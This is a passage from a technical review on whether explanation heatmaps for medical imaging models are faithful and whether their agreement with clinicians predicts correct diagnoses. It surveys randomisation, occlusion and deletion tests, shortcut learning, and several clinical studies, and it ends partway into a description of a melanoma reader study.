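Matching the clinicians' level of agreement is no achievement if that level is low. The best heatmap in Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' eye-tracking study did as well as a radiologist, but its corrected correlation was only about 0.03. Averaging more clinicians' judgements can help if their disagreement is mostly noise. With a correlation of 0.20 between clinicians, averaging ten of them raises the ceiling on an explanation's score from 0.45 to 0.85. With a correlation of 0.03, it raises the ceiling only from 0.17 to 0.49, so developers would do better to ask a different question.

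## Checking whether the model uses what the explanation highlights

An agreement score depends on the model, the explanation method and the clinicians. If a heatmap overlaps well with radiologists' outlines of a tumour, the model may be using the tumour, or the explanation method may highlight whatever is bright and compact. If the overlap is poor, the model may use something else, the method may have missed the evidence the model uses, or the radiologists may have outlined only part of the informative area. Researchers need to run experiments on the model to tell these cases apart.

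### High agreement from a method that ignores the decision

Tumours often stand out from the tissue around them, so a method that responds to edges or bright spots will find many of them without using the model. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods for a network that classifies brain tumours on MRI scans. Among the existing methods, LayerCAM had the highest hit rate, 30.7%. The researchers then replaced the weights of the network's final layer with random numbers, which left it unable to classify anything. LayerCAM's new heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the old ones, so its hit rate is weak evidence that the network's decisions depend on the tumours.

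A map can score well without any information about the patient. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, cites research on coronary artery calcium showing that a map of typical lesion locations can outscore trained classifiers.

### Faithful explanations that disagree with clinicians

When a model uses a shortcut away from the disease, a faithful explanation gets a low agreement score. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The models looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines one attention head, a component that determines which image patches a network combines. On one chest X-ray, the head gave 35% of its attention to a patch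 of printed text in the corner, 68 times an even share, and it favoured the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. A heatmap of that head would barely touch a radiologist's outline. (Attention to the text does not prove that the output depends on it, which would take a test with the text removed.)

Shortcuts close to the disease, such as a drain beside a pneumothorax, can produce high agreement between explanations and clinicians' judgement. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.94 on X-rays with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without. Models can also use signs of disease and shortcuts together. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heatmaps consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas such as the lower lungs, but some also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and printed annotations.

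Radiologists cannot recognise every shortcut by looking at a heatmap. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes models that pick up the scanner's manufacturer or the patient's sex, age or race, sometimes from cues that people cannot see.

Low agreement can also come from a valid signal that clinicians don't use. The review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* describes a model that predicted from microscope slides whether a breast tumour had oestrogen receptors. Its explanations pointed to the stroma, the connective tissue around the tumour cells, as a sign of a positive result. If pathologists had outlined only the tumour cells, their agreement with those explanations would have been low. The review says the finding needs a larger study. In *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*,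 researchers looked for such signals, using heatmaps to find tissue features of type 2 diabetes that nobody had specified in advance.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect something similar in their brain scans. Their own method's heatmaps had an enrichment of 4.2 for meningiomas, which have sharp borders, but only 1.7 for gliomas, which spread into the surrounding brain. The network may use the swelling around a glioma, which lies outside the outline, but they did not test this.

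| Situation | Is the explanation faithful? | Likely agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the lesion, and the method shows it | Yes | High |
| The method highlights lesions whatever the model does | No | High |
| The model uses a shortcut next to the lesion | Yes | High |
| The model uses a shortcut far from the lesion | Yes | Low |
| The model uses a valid signal that clinicians ignore | Yes | Low |
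| The model uses the lesion, but the method misses it | No | Low |

### How much a high score should change a developer's mind

Bayes' rule shows how little a high score may be worth. As an illustration with invented numbers, imagine that agreement is high for 80% of models that use the lesion and for 60% of models that do not. A developer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model uses the lesion should move to

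0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40 / 0.70 = 57%

after seeing high agreement. Low agreement would tell the developer more, because it occurs for 20% of the models that use the lesion and 40% of those that do not. The probability would drop to 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%.

A test is more informative when models that do not use the lesion rarely pass it. Suppose 80% of models that use the lesion pass a second test, and only 10% of the others do. A pass would then raise the probability that the model uses the lesion from 57% to 91%, provided the two results are otherwise unrelated. Repeating the agreement score with a second explanation method would usually add less, because both methods may respond to the same bright spots.

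### Hiding a region

The most direct second test is to hide the lesion and run the model again:

1. Record the model's output for the original image.
2. Fill the clinicians' region with something neutral, such as a continuation of the surrounding tissue, and record the new output.
3. Do the same for several regions of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and average the changes.
4. Subtract that average from the change in step 2.

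If a model's output for cancer drops from 90% to 60% when the lesion is hidden, and to 85% on average when the other regions are hidden, losing the lesion accounts for 30 − 5 = 25 points of the drop. Without step 3, developers could mistake the effect of altering the image for the effect of losing the lesion.

Jaheen used this test to find out why heatmaps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where healthy tissue looks white and can hide a tumour. On 1,345 mammograms with cancer, Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of the cancers in less dense breasts and 44% in dense ones. The cause could be the images, the classifiers or the explanation method. To test the images alone, Jaheen made a map without a classifier, subtracting a heavily blurred copy of each mammogram from a lightly blurred one so that small spots stood out. This map also did worse in dense breasts, but on a measure of how strongly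 a map concentrates on the lesion, its gap was about half of Grad-CAM's. Heatmaps from networks with random weights showed no gap.

The hiding test then showed that the classifiers relied less on the cancers in dense breasts, so part of the gap probably comes from what the classifiers use. The evidence is not conclusive, because the difference between Grad-CAM and the classifier-free map was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and much of the gap disappeared when Jaheen adjusted for the types of cancer in each group.

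Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used hiding to test the model separately from the explanation method. They asked six vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer, whether an X-ray showed a finding that experts had boxed. They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when the editor changed the rest of the image.

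Between about 1.5% and 20% of cases passed all the checks, depending on the model and the data. On one set of X-rays, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed them all. The questions were all about findings that experts had marked, so a model could get them right by always answering yes.

In the cases that passed, the model demonstrably used the boxed region, so a shortcut elsewhere cannot explain poor overlap. Grad-CAM's mean IoU with the boxes was only 34%, 9% and 20% on the three sets of X-rays. A method that highlighted areas large enough to cover almost every box completely had scores of 39%, 8% and 23%. The boxes may account for some of the mismatch, and the models may have used evidence outside them, but the low scores for all 11 existing methods suggest that the methods missed much of what the models used.

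Hiding an input may not reveal that a model relies on it if another input carries the same information. Guarrasi and colleagues' COVID-19 models were nearly as accurate with either data type alone as with both, so the two types must carry much of the same information. Hiding either one might change few outputs, even in a model that uses both. Developers should therefore also hide related evidence together.

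A simpler version of the test is to count how often a model still reports a finding after the part of the image showing it is hidden. *CheXthought* (2026) does this by blacking out that part of each X-ray, and also runs the models with no image.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A heatmap ranks every part of an image, and developers can test the whole ranking with a deletion curve. They hide the parts in order, from highest score to lowest, and record the model's output at each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, they start from a blank image and restore the parts in the same order, and a faithful ranking gives a large area.

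Here is an invented example for a model that gives the original image 0.90 and a blank one 0.10:

| Test and order | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, heatmap order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, heatmap order | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

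The percentages are the share of the image hidden or restored. Developers need the random order for comparison because the area also depends on the model. If a model's confidence stays high until most of the image is hidden, the deletion area will be large with any heatmap, so a value of 0.30 is hard to interpret without knowing that a random order gives 0.55.

### Randomising the weights

The test that LayerCAM failed shows whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Developers replace the model's weights with random numbers, starting with the final layer and working back towards the input, and compare the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmaps hardly change, they cannot be explaining the model's decision.

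| Method | Hit rate | Correlation after randomising the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 0.92 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.6% | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 0.33 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12.2% | 1.00 |

In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results, a developer who chose the existing method with the highest hit rate would have chosen one of the two that fail the test. The researchers conclude that image structure largely determines LayerCAM's and Eigen-CAM's heatmaps. That conclusion may be too strong for LayerCAM, whose correlation fell to about 0.55 when they also randomised earlier layers. Its heatmaps seem to depend partly on the features the network has learned to detect, but very little on how the final layer uses those features to decide.

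The result of a randomisation test can depend on how developers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), heatmaps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests failure, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a related criticism, that similarity can stay deceptively high because some of the image's structure survives in the activations of a random network.

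Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A method that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would pass easily, since changing the weights would change the patterns.

### Shifted, random and shuffled regions

Developers can also test the agreement score itself by comparing each heatmap with control regions, which should give lower scores. A shifted control moves the clinicians' region a short distance, a random control places it at random in the image, and a shuffled control uses a different patient's region, as in the earlier mismatched comparisons.

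The shuffled control, which uses other patients' regions, is a stricter test than the random one. If 20% of a heatmap's mass falls inside the patient's own region, 18% inside other patients' regions and 5% inside random regions, most of its advantage over random comes from highlighting where the finding usually appears. Only the shuffled control would reveal this for a finding such as an enlarged heart, which is always in roughly the same place.

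If a heatmap outperforms all the controls, it locates the finding in this patient. The model's output may still not depend on that finding, so developers also need the hiding test.

### Attention maps from medical vision-language models

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used both control regions and hiding parts of the image to test attention heatmaps, which developers often present as explanations of a vision-language model's answers (*Attention Without Grounding*). They studied the original version of MedGemma, a medical model, two fine-tuned versions of it, and other vision-language models. They also included two conventional chest X-ray classifiers, explained by Grad-CAM, to check that the localization tests could detect a good heatmap.

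They began with 637 X-rays on which radiologists had boxed a finding. For the original MedGemma, they kept the top 10% of attention scores and measured how well these covered the boxes:

| Box | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' box | 0.037 |
| Shifted box | 0.042 |
| Random box of random size | 0.048 |
| Random box far away | 0.052 |

The radiologists' boxes had the lowest coverage, but its 95% interval of 0.031 to 0.044 includes the figure for shifted boxes. Attention was therefore not necessarily lower on the findings than elsewhere, but it was clearly not higher. The fine-tuned versions showed the same pattern, as did attention from other groups of layers.

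For the hiding test, Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into 256 patches, hid one patch at a time and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then correlated these effects with attention across the patches, and compared how much of each fell inside the radiologists' box:

| Model | Correlation of attention with effect of hiding | Attention inside box | Effect of hiding inside box |
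|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 0.085 | 0.147 |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

For MedGemma and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, hiding patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less. For LLaVA-RAD the correlation was positive, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches had almost no effect.

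The last two columns show that attention can mislead in both directions. MedGemma depended on the boxed regions more than its attention suggested. Qwen3-VL had a fifth of its attention inside the boxes but only 3% of the effect of hiding, so an agreement score based on its attention would have made the model look more reliant on the findings than it was. (Qwen3-VL's figures come from a coarser grid of 64 patches.)

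All these correlations are weak, and on a second set of X-rays MedGemma's were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The safest conclusion is that attention is almost no guide to which patches matter. Changing the explanation method did not help. Integrated gradients also correlated negatively with the size of the effect, and the correlations for two other methods were close to zero.

On 643 X-rays with radiologists' outlines, both classifiers did significantly better than shuffled controls on every localization measure (p < 0.0001), so the measures can detect a heatmap that locates findings. But the contrast with MedGemma is smaller than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest in their conclusion. They stress that no vision-language heatmap had more than 22% of its mass inside the outlines, yet one of the classifiers had 21%. That classifier's hit rate was 37.5%, which was 12.5 points above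 its shuffled control. One version of MedGemma reached 39.7%, 17.1 points above its control, when the researchers multiplied its attention by the gradient.

They also report no patch-hiding correlation for the classifiers, so the study doesn't show whether a good classifier's heatmap would have passed that test. The test may be hard for any model to pass, because hiding one of 256 patches removes only a small piece of an enlarged heart, and the model can still use the rest.

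CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, did not provide attention maps, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the radiologists' whole box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. Hiding the box had a clearly larger effect on one set of X-rays (a difference of 0.57 when the regions were greyed out, or 0.69 when they were blurred) but not on the other (0.04, interval −0.03 to 0.10). A model can therefore use the right region on one hospital's images and not on another's, so developers should repeat the test on data from each hospital where they plan to use the model.

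### Better overlap without a clear gain in faithfulness

A training method that makes heatmaps overlap better with tumours does not necessarily make the model rely more on the tumours. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. They trained a network to distinguish three types of tumour, once in the usual way and once with an added objective called CGC. CGC rewards the network when flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM heatmap in the same way. It does not use the tumour outlines.

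| Measure | Usual training | With CGC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% | Slightly better |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% | Better |
| Mass inside tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Better |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Better |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Worse |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | None |

Akter and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps moved towards the tumours without a consistent gain in faithfulness. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five test groups, so they may be noise. Both areas rose by 0.05, which could also be because the new network was more confident at every step, even if its heatmaps ranked the pixels no better. Comparing each network's scores with those from a random pixel order would have helped to rule this out.

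The distinction is especially important with this data set because earlier researchers had shown that a model can predict the type of tumour in these scans from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain the image shows. For pituitary tumours, the network in the study was over 94% accurate with either kind of training, yet its hit rate stayed below 13%. The network may have been using the position of the slice, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse for small tumours.

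Overlap and faithfulness can improve together. *CAMAL* (2026) trained models to direct their attention towards outlined regions. Removing the highest-attention pixels then reduced the models' confidence faster than with an earlier method, and restoring those pixels raised it faster. This is consistent with Akter and colleagues' point that developers have to measure both overlap and faithfulness.

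### Faults of the faithfulness tests

Defenders of agreement scores can reply that faithfulness tests also have serious faults. An X-ray partly covered by a grey square is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output changes, the cause may be the square rather than the missing tissue, and filling the area differently might give a different result.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the fill matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions, and computed deletion curves for several explanation methods on 116 test scans. They hid patches in four ways: with an extreme black or white outside the normal range, with the darkest value in the scan, or by attention masking, which makes the network ignore a patch altogether. Lower areas are better:

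| Order of deletion | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method was within 0.01 of a random order, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this poor separation to unnatural inputs. The black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so the order in which they are placed hardly matters. With attention masking, HiResCAM was clearly better than random.

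In this study, the ranking of methods changed with the fill, but the best two were the same every time and differed by at most 0.01. The results are a strong argument against extreme fills but a much weaker one against deletion tests in general. It covers one model, with an accuracy of only 57%.

Uncertainty about the tests also makes it easy to dismiss an unwelcome result. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' new method had the best hit rate and insertion area on brain scans but a worse deletion area than most of the others. They attribute the poor deletion result to the unnatural images that deletion creates, and they consider the deletion test least trustworthy on medical scans. They may be right, but the insertion test, on which their method did best, also uses incomplete images. Developers should choose the test and the fill before they see the results, as they should with agreement measures.

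More natural fills reduce the problem. Jaheen filled hidden areas from neighbouring tissue, and Xiong and colleagues used an image editor to replace a finding with a normal appearance, though an editor can make mistakes or leave traces. Developers can also report results for two fills, each compared with hiding areas in a random order. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 explanation methods on ten medical data sets and a set of everyday photographs, and found that the rankings varied significantly with the type of network, so developers cannot rely on someone else's ranking.

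These faults make faithfulness tests imperfect evidence about the model, but they do not turn agreement into a substitute.

### Plausibility as an aim of its own

Developers still have good reasons to want plausible explanations. A doctor can compare a highlighted shadow with the patient's symptoms and earlier X-rays, but can do little with a faithful map of scattered pixels. Poolpol and colleagues observe that clinicians mainly want to know whether an explanation matches plausible features of disease. A hospital might reasonably require a model to use evidence that its doctors understand, even if a less familiar signal would predict slightly better.

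Plausibility becomes a problem when developers choose an explanation method for its agreement score alone, because they may pick one like LayerCAM that would look convincing even with a broken model. It is safer to first discard the methods that fail faithfulness tests, then choose the most plausible of the rest. Even then, plausibility is a poor guide to whether a particular output is correct, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* found.

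A low agreement score is most useful as a prompt to investigate. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, developers of a COVID-19 model found from a heatmap that it relied heavily on the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. They suggest that some hospitals or newer machines may include the letter more often, or that staff may place it differently when a patient lies face down, as many COVID-19 patients do. No radiologist would have outlined the letter, so the agreement score would have been low for such images.

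To find the cause of a low score, developers can hide what the heatmap highlights and what the clinicians marked, one at a time:

| Hiding the highlighted area | Hiding the clinicians' region | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output changes | No change | The model uses other evidence | Find out whether it is a shortcut or a valid signal |
| No change | Output changes | The explanation method missed the evidence | Try another method |
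| Output changes | Output changes | The model uses both | Check the evidence outside the clinicians' region |
| No change | No change | The evidence is duplicated, or the model barely uses the image | Hide both together, then run the model without the image |

If the model uses other evidence, developers can test it on patients in whom that evidence and the disease occur separately, such as people with a pneumothorax but no drain. A shortcut will fail on these patients, while a valid signal should still predict the disease in new hospitals. Once developers identify a shortcut, they can remove it from the training images or add images that break its link with the disease. *RoentMod* (2025) describes image-editing models that can produce such images, and cites a case in which training on edited images improved a classifier's performance on four conditions.

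## Whether agreement predicts correct diagnoses or helps clinicians

Clinicians who see an explanation usually want to know whether to believe the model's output for a particular patient. They often infer that the model is probably right if the explanation highlights the areas they would examine themselves. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, six neurosurgeons rated heatmaps of brain tumours. They tended to assume that a heatmap faithfully showed how the model reached its decision, so they would accept or reject the model's suggestion according to how plausible the heatmap looked.

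To test whether agreement predicts correct diagnoses, developers need an agreement score and the correct answer for each patient. They can calculate an AUC for error detection, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 if agreement is uninformative). Agreement should also add information beyond the model's own confidence, which is already available for every output.

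### Small studies with mixed results

The four example patients in Guarrasi and colleagues' study fitted the inference, but larger samples give a less consistent picture. The clearest positive result concerns models that outline brain tumours. *Clinical Interpretability of Deep Learning Segmentation Through Shapley-Derived Agreement and Uncertainty Metrics* (2025) ranks four kinds of MRI scan by how much each one improves the model's outline, and compares this order with a human one. Two medical students stood in for clinicians. They followed a published protocol to rank the four kinds of scan for each of 101 cases. The study also used one fixed order from the protocol, in which two kinds of scan are joint third. The agreement score is

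1 − (sum of the differences in rank) / 8

A model that follows the fixed order exactly scores only 0.875, because its ranking has no ties. Agreement with the fixed order was significantly higher when the model's outline had a Dice coefficient above 0.6 than when the coefficient was below 0.5. The students' rankings gave a similar but less consistent result.

Part of this link is probably built into the method. The importance score of each kind of scan is its contribution to the Dice coefficient, so all four scores are small when the outline is poor. If they add up to 0.08, tiny differences decide the ranking, which becomes nearly random and will tend to agree less with the protocol. The model's rankings did vary more between its five trained copies when the Dice coefficient was low (a correlation of −0.58). Calculating the scores also requires the true outline, so clinicians cannot use them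 to spot a poor outline in a new patient.

*Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (Pičulin, Smole and colleagues, 2022) compared experts' acceptance of explanations with the accuracy of models for a genetic heart disease. The models predicted six measures of a patient's heart ten years ahead. Thirteen experts studied ten patients, predicted the changes themselves, and judged whether statements based on SHAP scores were true or false. One statement was that the current diameter of the left atrium, an upper chamber of the heart, would cause that diameter to decrease.

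The experts accepted the smallest share of statements for left atrial diameter, which was also the only measure that the model did not predict better than they did. Pičulin and colleagues treat the two results as consistent. But the model's average error was 1.70 steps on the experts' scale, against 1.69 for the experts, which is no real difference with ten patients. Cross-validation on the full data gives the opposite picture:

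| Measure | Statements accepted | Error on the ten patients | Error in cross-validation, relative to assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms | 73% | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Left ventricle diameter, relaxed | 52% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Share of blood pumped out per beat | 49% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Left atrial volume | 48% | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Left ventricle diameter, contracted | 47% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
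| Left atrial diameter | 36% | 1.70 | 0.46 |

On the ten patients, acceptance tended to be higher for the measures with smaller errors (the rank correlation between acceptance and accuracy was 0.66). In cross-validation, acceptance was higher for the measures with larger relative errors (−0.94). Six related measures are too few for either correlation to establish whether acceptance predicts accuracy, and neither can show whether an individual patient's prediction is right.

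*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* did compare individual patients. Its model classified brain tumours as lower-grade or high-grade with an accuracy of about 88%, and 16 explanation methods produced heatmaps for four kinds of MRI scan. The plausibility score takes the share of the heatmap's mass that falls inside the tumour outline on each kind of scan, then averages the four shares with weights *φ*:

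score = Σ(*φ* × share inside tumour) / Σ*φ*

For example, if only two kinds of scan matter, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and shares of 0.5 and 0.9, the score is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.60. The idea of weighting came from the neurosurgeons, one of whom spent 90% of the reading time on a single kind of scan. But the weights come from the model, since they measure how much accuracy it loses when the tumour is hidden on each kind of scan. The neurosurgeons' ratings of the heatmaps correlated at only 0.43 with the score, and the neurosurgeons agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16).

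Plausibility differed significantly between correct and wrong predictions for 12 of the 16 methods, but the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily. The researchers therefore conclude that plausibility is not a reliable sign of a wrong prediction.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose plausibility averages 0.50 for 300 correct predictions and 0.38 for 45 wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in each group. The difference is significant (p = 0.01), but the AUC for error detection is only 0.61. A clinician who distrusted every prediction scoring below 0.44 would distrust about 126 correct ones and 26 wrong ones. Only 17% of the distrusted predictions would be wrong, compared with 13% of all predictions.

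Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, found no link between a model's agreement with physicians and whether its predictions were correct. The model used MRI scans and 18 clinical variables to predict whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in the pelvis, which surgery later confirmed or ruled out. A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist jointly scored each heatmap from 1 (mostly on the lymph node area) to 3 (mostly elsewhere), without knowing whether the cancer had spread. They also agreed on one ranking of the clinical variables, which the researchers compared with the model's ranking for each patient.

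| Correlation with a correct prediction | 60 validation patients | 100 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' heatmap score | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Match with experts' ranking of variables | 0.11 | −0.03 |

None of these correlations was significant. The model's own uncertainty was more informative. Kobayashi and colleagues measured this uncertainty by running the model on 100 slightly different crops of each scan and calculating how much its output varied. In the test patients, the uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.30 with correctness (p = 0.003). Adding the two agreement scores weakened the correlation slightly, to −0.28.

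A heatmap over the lymph nodes may not help if the decisive evidence isn't visible there. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that MRI can miss small metastases and that inflammation can enlarge healthy nodes.

With 100 patients, however, the study could have missed a weak link between agreement and correct diagnoses. The 95% intervals extend to a correlation of about 0.2 in the useful direction, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.6 for detecting errors. The model was also right for only 60% of the test patients, and its ranking of the variables barely matched the experts' (a mean correlation of 0.11), so there was little agreement to study.

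### A large test at three sites

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested error detection on a much larger scale. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one US hospital. They then tested both models on X-rays of other patients from that hospital and of patients from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 findings per X-ray. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the findings a model reported were absent according to the reference labels.

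On the 520 findings that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

To detect errors, the researchers measured enrichment, which is how strongly each heatmap concentrates on the chest compared with an even spread. Software marked the chest, so enrichment can be calculated without a clinician.

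This measures plausibility much more coarsely than overlap with a clinician's outline does. If the chest fills half the image, a heatmap entirely on the healthy right lung scores 2, the same as one entirely on a tumour in the left lung. The study therefore cannot rule out that overlap with an outline would detect errors better. But a hospital could calculate the chest measure automatically for every new patient, whereas an outline requires a clinician to read the X-ray first.

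The AUCs below show how well each measure separated correct from wrong reports of a finding. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and its cut-off. For the last column, the researchers added heatmap concentration to a detector that already used confidence and how little the output changed when they mirrored the X-ray.

| Model and site | Confidence | Heatmap concentration | Change from adding concentration |
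|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, training hospital | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site. Model confidence was also at most a modest guide to whether a report was correct. At Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reports were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50.3%.

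For the convolutional network, reports with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital, after allowing for confidence, but more often right at Hanoi. The detector had learned the training hospital's pattern, so adding concentration made it worse at Hanoi.

The mix of findings probably caused much of the reversal. At the training hospital, the median concentration was 1.9 for enlarged hearts and 1.5 for pneumothorax. Even if each finding's heatmaps look the same whether the model is right or wrong, concentrated heatmaps will go with correct outputs at a hospital where most reports of an enlarged heart are right and most reports of pneumothorax are wrong, and with errors where the opposite holds. Within single findings, concentration barely distinguished correct outputs from errors at either the training hospital or Hanoi (median AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53).

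Some of the apparent errors at the training hospital may also have been correct, because the labels there came from written reports and probably missed some real findings. Heatmaps for those findings would look plausible, which could hide a link between plausibility and correctness. This problem would not explain the weak results at Stanford, where several radiologists had agreed on the labels.

Confident errors often have plausible heatmaps because the model has responded to something in the chest that resembles the finding. In this kind of convolutional network, there is even an exact relation between the heatmap and the output. Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, the heatmap's values *M* add up to

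Σ*M* = *HW*(*z* − *b*)

where *HW* is the number of positions in the heatmap, *z* is the model's score for the finding, and *b* is a constant. The heatmap spreads the evidence behind the score across the image, so it is not a second opinion on the output. It does add information about where the evidence lies, but in this study the location was a poor guide to errors.

Concentration was more useful for findings that a model had missed. When the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from each new site, adding concentration raised the AUC by up to 0.052. In these detectors, a concentrated heatmap suggested a missed finding, because it often meant that the model had found some evidence for the finding but too little to report it.

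Hospitals with their own labelled cases would probably do better to use them to reset the model's cut-offs. With its original cut-off, the convolutional network detected 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford, compared with 42.4% at the training hospital, though it still ranked patients well (an AUC of 0.83).

### Why the results differ

| Task | Source of the reference | Did agreement go with correctness? | Compared with confidence? |
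|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumours | Two medical students and a protocol | Yes, but partly by construction | No |
| Predicting heart disease | Thirteen experts' true-or-false answers | Depends on how error is measured | No |
| Grading brain tumours | Tumour outlines, weighted by the model's use of each scan | For 12 of 16 methods, weakly | No |
| Spread of rectal cancer | Three experts' joint scores and ranking | No | Yes |
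| Chest X-ray findings | Chest region marked by software | Depends on the site and model | Yes |

The two studies that compared agreement with confidence found little or no benefit from agreement. This makes sense if agreement and confidence both depend on how easy the case is. A large, clear tumour is easier to classify and easier for a heatmap to highlight.

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. It is right on 95% of the easy cases, and its heatmaps agree well with clinicians on 80% of them. For the hard cases, the figures are 65% and 30%. Within each group, agreement and correctness are unrelated. Across all 200 cases, the model is right on 87% of those with good agreement and 72% of the others. Agreement seems to predict correctness, but a clinician who already knows whether the case is easy learns nothing more from it. The model's confidence may already provide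 much of the same information.

The reversal at Hanoi shows another weakness of single-site studies. A positive link in one hospital's data may not hold elsewhere, or even at the same hospital if its mix of patients changes.

### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

Agreement could affect what clinicians do even if it does not predict correctness. Explanations can raise clinicians' trust (how much they say they rely on the model) and acceptance (how often their decisions match its output) without improving their accuracy (how often their decisions are right).

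Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) measured all three in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. Their system distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. It explains each diagnosis by naming features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns, and outlining where it found them. It learned to do this from 14 dermatologists' annotations of 3,611 images.

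The 116 participants in the reader study diagnosed images without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. In the first phase, before seeing any explanation, they also selected the features behind their own diagnosis and marked them on the image.

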